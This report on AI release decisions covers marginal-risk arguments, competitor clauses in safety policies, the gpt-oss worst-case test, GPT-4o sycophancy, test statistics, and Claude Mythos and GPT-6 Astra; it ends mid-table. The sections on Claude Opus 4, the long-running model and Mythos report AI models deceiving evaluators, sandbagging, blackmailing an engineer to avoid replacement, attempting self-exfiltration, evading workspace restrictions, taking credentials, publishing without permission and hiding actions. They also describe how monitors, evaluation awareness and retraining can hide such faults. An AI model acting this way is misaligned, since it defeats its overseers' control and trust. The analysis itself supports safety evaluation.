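*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. A model that recites facts about a pathogen, for instance, may add no risk if a library holds the same facts. The paper asks researchers who warn about a threat to describe it precisely, establish how serious it already is, and account for existing defences. They should then estimate how much the model adds to the threat and how easily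 society could defend itself against the addition. The paper applies this approach to earlier research and finds too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

The usual reply is that a small addition to an extreme risk can still be large in absolute terms. If a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people from 1% to 1.01%, the risk grows by only a hundredth, but expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. Small additions also build up, as they could in GPT-2's staged release. If each of twenty releases increases the existing risk by 5%, the final risk is about 2.7 times the original.

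But nobody can measure a change from 1% to 1.01%. If people can simply assume such a number, they can use it to argue against releasing any model, or against publishing a biology textbook. The reply is more convincing when testers can point to a specific obstacle that the model removes, such as a laboratory step that untrained people usually fail. It is also more convincing for biological weapons than for spam, where no single success is a catastrophe.

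OpenAI's framework defines the High threshold for biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a competitor's release in 2026 can't bring a model below the threshold. If the comparison were always with the latest products, the threshold would rise each time someone released a dangerous model. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models at the next stage, when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

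### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to estimate marginal risk in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the main study, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

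They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to improve it in two areas. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with leading open-weight models from other developers.

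The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that existing open models, without special training, came close to the altered version on most of the biology tests. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

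The study's comparison with o3 indicated whether gpt-oss was dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, and its comparison with other open models indicated how much the release would add to the capabilities already available. If gpt-oss had reached the High level but only matched other open models, OpenAI would have had to justify the release solely on the grounds that it added little. Because gpt-oss didn't reach that level, the decision is easier to defend, but it doesn't test whether that justification would be enough on its own.

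The design was much tougher than a test of the unmodified model because it accounted for people modifying the weights. But OpenAI could only guess how much others would later improve on its attempt, and the comparison with existing open models depended on what their developers had already chosen to publish.

### When competitors release without safeguards

The marginal-risk argument also applies when another developer has already released a dangerous model. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

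In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if everyone did.

Anthropic changed its position the most. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next safety level. That version already made an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

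Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, "that could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. *TIME* reported that Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

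Anthropic now relies more on disclosure in place of the old pledge. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, includes recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and published risk reports with rules for outside review. A separate appendix now contains the company's commitments about competitors. When it introduced version 3, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but a risk report doesn't itself oblige the company to stop.

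In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes but wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees they had talked to never suggested the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

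The pledge was never completely unconditional, but the earlier exceptions applied only once a rival had behaved recklessly. Anyone who relied on the policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause in other circumstances. Outsiders no longer have a rule they can hold Anthropic to, though a company can still withhold a model without having promised to, as Anthropic showed when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview later in 2026.

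The best argument for competitor clauses is that a careful company can't reduce a risk that another company has already created. If it holds back anyway, it may lose customers and influence to the less careful company, and defenders may lose access to a useful model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's clause because a company that can lower its safeguards openly has less reason to pretend they are adequate, but it doubts that OpenAI will keep its protections stronger than a rival's.

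The clauses also give a company a reason to look for faults in its rivals' safeguards, which it can observe only from outside. They can also weaken protection across the industry. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and their safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 30% of attempted attacks. If the first two need only do better than the third, both could drop to 35%. The decline would end there, since no company would have to undercut the weakest. But an attacker would then have three poorly protected models to try.

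How bad this is depends on who can use the third company's model. If every attacker already has access to it, the other two add little danger by relaxing their rules. If it is available in only one country, or its owner bans people who misuse it, relaxing the rules would give many attackers access to such a model for the first time. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, provided the company considers who can use the rival's model as well as how weak its safeguards are.

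## In what ways can a model be too unfinished to release?

A developer that withholds a model for its capabilities has often written down a threshold beforehand. Readiness is harder to define in advance. Developers tend to find out what they won't accept when they see a disappointing score, a gap in the tests or an incident, and each of these needs a different fix.

### Poor performance: Meta's Behemoth

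Meta planned to release Behemoth, its flagship Llama model, in April 2025, but postponed it to June and then to the autumn or later. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, attributes the delay to engineers' struggle to improve the model substantially. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that some staff wondered whether Behemoth improved on earlier versions enough to justify a release.

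The evidence came from Meta's internal tests, and it was more awkward because Meta had already announced that Behemoth beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on some tests. Its engineers feared that the model's actual performance wouldn't match that claim. Published scores were a poor guide to the performance of released models anyway. Dow Jones also reported that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of a smaller Llama model on a popular chatbot leaderboard, then released a different version to the public.

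Meta finished training Behemoth, but the model's internal results stayed poor. After the company announced a new Superintelligence Lab in June, the Behemoth teams stopped running new tests, and senior members of the lab discussed abandoning the model for a closed one, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company hadn't released everything it had developed in the past, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Meta's next model was Muse Spark, which the new lab unveiled on 8 April 2026. The business magazine Fortune (2026) described it as competitive with the leading models on many tasks.

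Besides Behemoth, Meta also held back a model called Avocado for weak results. In March 2026 the company postponed its release until at least May because its performance fell between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, according to Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026). Avocado trailed the best models in reasoning, programming and writing, although it beat Meta's previous model, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*.

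The standard for "good enough" depends on what competitors are selling, and it rises while the developer is still working on the model. Poor performance is therefore the most commercial reason to consider a model unfinished. It is also the opposite of withholding a model for being too capable, since Behemoth would have been easier to release if it had been more capable.

### Incomplete testing: OpenAI's open-weight model

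OpenAI delayed the model it later called gpt-oss twice in 2025. The first time, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result but never explained it, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The second delay came in July, about a week before the planned launch. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said that, with its weights public, "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

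Neither man mentioned a fault in the model. OpenAI held it back because it needed more evidence. It published the weights on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later. By then it had tested versions of the model that it had deliberately trained to be dangerous, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the results informed the decision to release.

The evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang had also checked the method as outside reviewers, and made 22 recommendations between them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It gave the altered model more training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, wrote a new test on the same subject with material the model couldn't have seen before, and replaced an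 outdated virology test.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 on biology tasks, so the case for release would have been weaker if DeepSeek's model had been the only comparison. But two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and they were good enough for OpenAI to conclude that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A release can therefore become easier to justify during testing because other open models have come out, even if the testers learn nothing alarming or reassuring about the model itself.

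It is also unclear when testing of this kind is complete. OpenAI went ahead while three of the urgent recommendations were still outstanding. That may have been reasonable, since a reviewer can always think of one more test, but the company that wanted to publish also judged whether testing was complete.

### Unsafe behaviour before release: an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside safety group, to look for signs that the model would deceive or sabotage the people in charge of it. Apollo put an early snapshot of the model in fictional settings, some of them invented companies, and gave it a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message. Most of these prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none resembled the usual request for a helpful, honest assistant. Apollo then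 watched what the model did when deception would help it reach the goal.

The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It took more initiative than earlier models had, and it sometimes kept up the lie when Apollo questioned it afterwards. In some runs, it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Even so, Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

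Apollo objected to how the model behaved but judged it unable to do the worst damage. This makes the case an unusually clear example of objecting to a release because the model is unfinished.

Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests and attributed most of it to a broader fault. Early snapshots would obey harmful system prompts even in extreme cases, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and they restored it. Anthropic didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it also needed to make several other changes to its training methods. In one test, the system prompt had the model work on a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier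 Claude models.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. After running similar scenarios itself, it judged that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. This is plausible, since Anthropic had found a large part of the cause and its own measurements had improved. But it had also said that excessive obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", and a big fault can easily hide smaller ones until the developer fixes it. Repeating Apollo's tests could have measured what was left.

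Anthropic knew that the final model still had faults. In one test scenario, the model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values. In other tests, a model that believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's computers would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this behaviour very late, so most of it remained. The company relied instead on its computer security and on its finding that the model rarely began such attempts.

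Anthropic concluded that the model was about as prone to misbehave overall as its predecessors, but that its greater abilities implied some increase in risk. This comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's last comparison of GPT-2 sizes, because it is reassuring only if the previous release was acceptable. The public knows about Apollo's advice because Anthropic published it at launch. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI were being criticized at the time for late or missing reports on their own models.

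### Unsafe behaviour in use: OpenAI's long-running model

Apollo found its problem before anyone depended on the model, but in 2026 OpenAI found one only after a limited number of its staff had started using a model under monitoring. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it then behaved in ways that none of the company's tests had captured. It got around restrictions meant to confine it to its own workspace, whereas earlier models had usually given up at such barriers. In one case, it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally.

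OpenAI paused access. There were problems with the model's behaviour, and the safeguards were incomplete. Many existing controls checked one action at a time, so the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI addressed both. It wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained this model to retain them. Finally, it built a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

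To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is modest evidence because OpenAI already knew about the tasks in it, and the model doesn't necessarily repeat a bad action on a second run. The weeks of ordinary work are stronger evidence because nobody had picked the tasks as a test, though a failure that both the monitor and the users missed wouldn't appear in the record. OpenAI had also retrained the model and added a new system of supervision before giving it back to staff, so the good record doesn't establish that the model would behave as well without the monitor.

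Missing safeguards can delay training as well as access. OpenAI used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its protections, according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research.

### A fault that passed the tests: GPT-4o

OpenAI, by contrast, considered withholding its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 but decided to release it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear).

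The automated tests of skill and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, which was strange because its published rules for model behaviour already had a section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

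The only warning came from some of the experts who try out each model by hand, who said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers, above all the users' approval, than to this vague unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial could hardly have settled the matter, because the fault was flattery and the people it pleased were poor judges of it. Users would probably approve of a more flattering assistant as well as a better one.

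By the Sunday after the rollout, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

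Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update, but it wouldn't have had to. Someone must still decide how much weight to give such unease. OpenAI would release very little if every complaint about tone blocked a launch, but the new rule would be worthless unless some complaints did.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Developers release models that still have faults. In a test of 4,000 factual questions without web access, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gave a wrong answer 78% of the time, and the smaller one 91%. OpenAI had expected high error rates from models of this size, and released both along with these figures. In practice, a model is finished when its remaining faults are acceptable for its intended use, given the protections around it.

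A high rate of wrong answers is at least easy to measure. Rare and serious faults are much harder, because the tester has to show that something hardly ever happens. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of tasks, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that n test tasks pass without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean result became surprising. At the usual 95% confidence level, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is where

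(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Test tasks with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

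The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but a clean result can't establish that. 1,000 clean trials would be more than enough for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but for a model that might sabotage its owner's computers and that performs a million tasks a day, they would be consistent with up to 3,000 incidents daily.

The same arithmetic applies to repairs. Heron, the imaginary programming model, switched off its monitoring tool in 2% of long tasks. After retraining it, the engineers would need about 150 clean long tasks to show, at this level of confidence, that the fault had become rarer. If each task takes a day of computing, the test would use about 150 days of computing and still not show that the fault was gone.

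### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what the model will do later. OpenAI's long-running model broke this assumption, because its tests were too short. Suppose a model passes 1,000 one-hour tests without a failure. The rule still allows a failure rate of 0.3% per hour. In a session of 100 hours, the chance of at least one failure would then be

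1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

An upper limit on risk based on one-hour tests assumes that the risk stays the same from hour to hour, but OpenAI found that its models remembered their instructions less well as sessions went on. More one-hour tests would lower the limit but would not reveal a fault that develops only on the third day.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. Anthropic noted that Apollo's prompts were much more extreme than what most customers would write, so the high rates of deception Apollo found don't carry over to ordinary work. It added that the toy settings left the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still found the sharp increase over its previous model highly concerning. That concern seems justified, since artificial tests are better at comparing two models than at predicting how often either will misbehave in ordinary use.

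OpenAI had tested many of the changes to GPT-4o separately before combining them. The fault seems to have come from the combination, so more tests of the separate changes would not have caught it.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4 for this awareness by running an automated classifier over 414 transcripts of simulated conversations with the final version. It found 5 in which the model seemed to remark that the situation was artificial. In the same simulated settings, Anthropic counted 3 such cases for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released on the same day as Opus 4.

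Anthropic found the Opus 4 figure, five in 414 or about 1.2%, fairly reassuring. The remarks usually came late in a conversation, after the testers had already seen how the model behaved, and mostly in the least believable scenarios. But the classifier could count only explicit remarks, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also lacked the data to tell whether the model behaved differently when it made such remarks.

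If a model recognises half of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other half are informative, and the limit doubles to about 6/n. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Testers don't know what proportion the model recognises, and more realistic tests help them find out, while more tests of the same kind don't. This is one reason to build tests from real incidents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

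### When retraining hides a fault

After finding a fault in a model's behavior, developers usually train the model not to repeat it. If the fault then disappears from the tests, they can't tell from the scores whether the model has lost the tendency or has learned to avoid it only in situations like the ones it was trained on.

The retrained Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts only very rarely. But it could still do so when someone also wrote the beginning of its answers, usually at every turn of the conversation and often with specialist knowledge that a typical user would lack. The training had made the behaviour hard to bring out but had not removed it. For many purposes this is good enough, because a fault that appears only after such deliberate effort has become a problem of misuse, which the developer can deal with through filters and monitoring, as it would with a dangerous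 capability. It is less reassuring for faults that the model might show without any outside effort, such as deceiving its developer.

An early snapshot of the same model also sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from experiments that Anthropic had helped to publish, because about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments had ended up in its pretraining data. Anthropic trained the model on prompts from the experiments, paired with answers modelled on the behaviour of an older model that had not been trained on the transcripts. This largely removed the role-playing. Anthropic had relied on tests based on these experiments for earlier models, but it could not do so for this one, because the model had been trained on material from them.

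Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests entirely separate from training, so that a good score can't come from practice on the same material. They can also check whether an improvement carries over to real work. OpenAI reports that the long-running model's better results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour once staff were using it again. Real use gives the most direct evidence of whether these repairs have removed a fault, but a developer can collect that evidence only by letting people use a model that it isn't yet sure about.

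## Which reason applied to Claude Mythos Preview and to GPT-6 Astra?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, just under four weeks after first warning that the model might be dangerous. Both models were exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and both companies also worried about what such models might do on their own initiative. At first glance, either concern could explain each company's decision.

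### What Mythos Preview could do

By April, Anthropic's older cybersecurity tests had become too easy to be useful. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts. Anthropic gave more weight to tests on real software because a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures.

In one of these, CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded at 83% of the 1,507 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

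The gap was much wider when the models had to turn flaws into attacks. Anthropic collected crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked each model to use them to run its own code and copy a secret. In earlier work on the same flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. However, Anthropic ran this test without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so the attacks would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

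Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model also found thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without giving attackers the details now.

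Outside testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected business networks by itself, and that it might do better with a larger computing budget. An early snapshot was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the snapshot failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. The evidence was therefore much stronger that the model could find flaws than that it could defeat a well-defended organisation. Finding flaws was enough to cause concern, because a criminal with the same list of flaws could start using them before anyone repaired them.

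### Restricted access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose members maintain widely used software but often couldn't pay for such a model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

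Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of request. The first kind, such as asking for a computer worm, is almost never innocent. The second, such as asking for a program that exploits a flaw, can be legitimate but could do a lot of harm. The third, such as asking the model to search for flaws, is common in ordinary security work. Anthropic didn't let the classifiers block any requests, because its partners needed the model for work that a strict filter would stop. For later public models, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

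In Glasswing, Anthropic controlled who used the model and left its capabilities intact. This makes sense if the danger comes from malicious users. It would be a strange way to handle a model whose own behaviour was unsafe, since the partners were going to run it on some of the world's most important software.

### A decision outside the policy

In a footnote to Claude Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to release the model to everyone "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under the policy covered known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in all the areas it assessed, and thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

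Anthropic deserves credit for holding back its best model when its own policy didn't require it. But the policy didn't cover a danger that Anthropic considered serious enough to give up general sales. And because the decision wasn't triggered by a threshold, there was also no threshold for ending it, so Anthropic could release a similar model whenever it thought its safeguards were good enough.

### Better behaved but riskier

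The alignment findings make it less clear that capability was the only reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned on almost every measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up much harder climbs.

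The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one. If staff give it twice as many tasks, and each failure does three times as much damage because the model has more skill and more access, the expected harm is

½ × 2 × 3 = 3

times what it was before. Better average behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk.

During use by Anthropic's staff, earlier snapshots had got around restrictions, looked for passwords and other credentials they hadn't been given, and published material without permission. In rare cases they also hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. It changed the training several times in response and saw no comparably severe behaviour in the final model. Even so, it urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

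Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimates the remaining risk by considering separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It concludes that the overall risk from misalignment is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't consider these errors dangerous at this level of capability, but thought the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

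These findings cover a model that Anthropic was already withholding. Since the public had no access, Anthropic left out the ways general use might lead to harm. Its "very low" rating is therefore good evidence about why it felt able to use Mythos Preview itself and share it with partners, but much weaker evidence that the model behaved well enough for a general release.

### One model in two forms

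A better test of Anthropic's original reason came two months later, on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two models have the same weights. Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, but far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, then the best of Anthropic's ordinary models. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tests because its filters send cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

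The new model was slightly more skilled than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic rated its behaviour as slightly worse. Anthropic still offered it to everyone once it had filters against misuse. If behaviour had been the main obstacle in April, the new model would have been a worse candidate for release than Mythos Preview.

The answers to the two questions at the start of this report suggest that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Anthropic probably would not have released an equally capable but better-behaved model in April, because it said then that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and better behaviour would not have removed that need. It probably would have released a weaker model that behaved the same, since it was already selling Opus 4.6, which was weaker and, by Anthropic's own measures, behaved worse.

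Capability may not have been the only reason, since Anthropic wrote that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of its cyber skills. Anthropic may also have become more tolerant of bad behaviour between April and June, which the comparison can't show. Once Fable 5 was public, Anthropic still considered the overall alignment risk low, but it had to assess new ways the model might cause harm, such as undermining research at other AI companies or decisions within major governments. It had accepted a somewhat larger behavioural risk to release the model more widely.

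Anthropic needed filters because of the model's dangerous capabilities, but the length of the delay depended on when the filters were ready. In April it planned to introduce them first with a new Opus model, where a mistake would matter less. Part of the nine weeks between the two announcements was therefore spent on engineering.

Fable's filters also covered biology and chemistry, where Anthropic thought the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model to be below its threshold for new weapons. Other filters blocked attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation and requests for help developing leading AI models. Anthropic justified the filter on AI development by saying that such help could speed up companies with weaker safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's business, since its terms already banned customers from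 using Claude to build competing models.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement, apart from an interruption in June when US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but security teams and life scientists have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. In October, Anthropic reorganised its programme for security teams into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

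The boundary between the restricted Mythos line and the ordinary Opus line has also become less clear. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic recently reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Anthropic evidently no longer treats Opus 5.5's level of skill as a reason to keep a whole model from the public, provided that the safeguards work.

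### Astra from warning to release

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of 6 August 2026, was that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It told the public the next day. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

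Part of the delay came instead from OpenAI's decision to pause some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into that company's systems during a test. OpenAI paused the training because of poor containment, which would have made sense even if Astra had turned out to be harmless. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

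OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it stopped only the work that did not meet its new rules and continued the rest. This keeps the promise only if the rules it announced on 7 August count as specifying adequate safeguards.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in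 an attack.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

The definition of Critical that OpenAI seems to have applied refers to "many" well-protected systems, and these examples involve only a few. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the rest of its evidence fills the gap. Still, the rating brought extra work and delay, so the company had some reason to avoid it. (A frightening rating can also be good publicity, of course.)

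OpenAI released Astra two days later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following week. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses but blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company admitted the limits would also obstruct some legitimate security work.

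### Two dangers and two sets of protections

OpenAI distinguished between two risks, that people might use Astra for an attack and that Astra itself might attack something without permission, and it has separate protections for each.

| | Against malicious users | Against unauthorised acts by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests, with a stricter limit for high-risk accounts | Training to obey security restrictions and stay within the assigned task |
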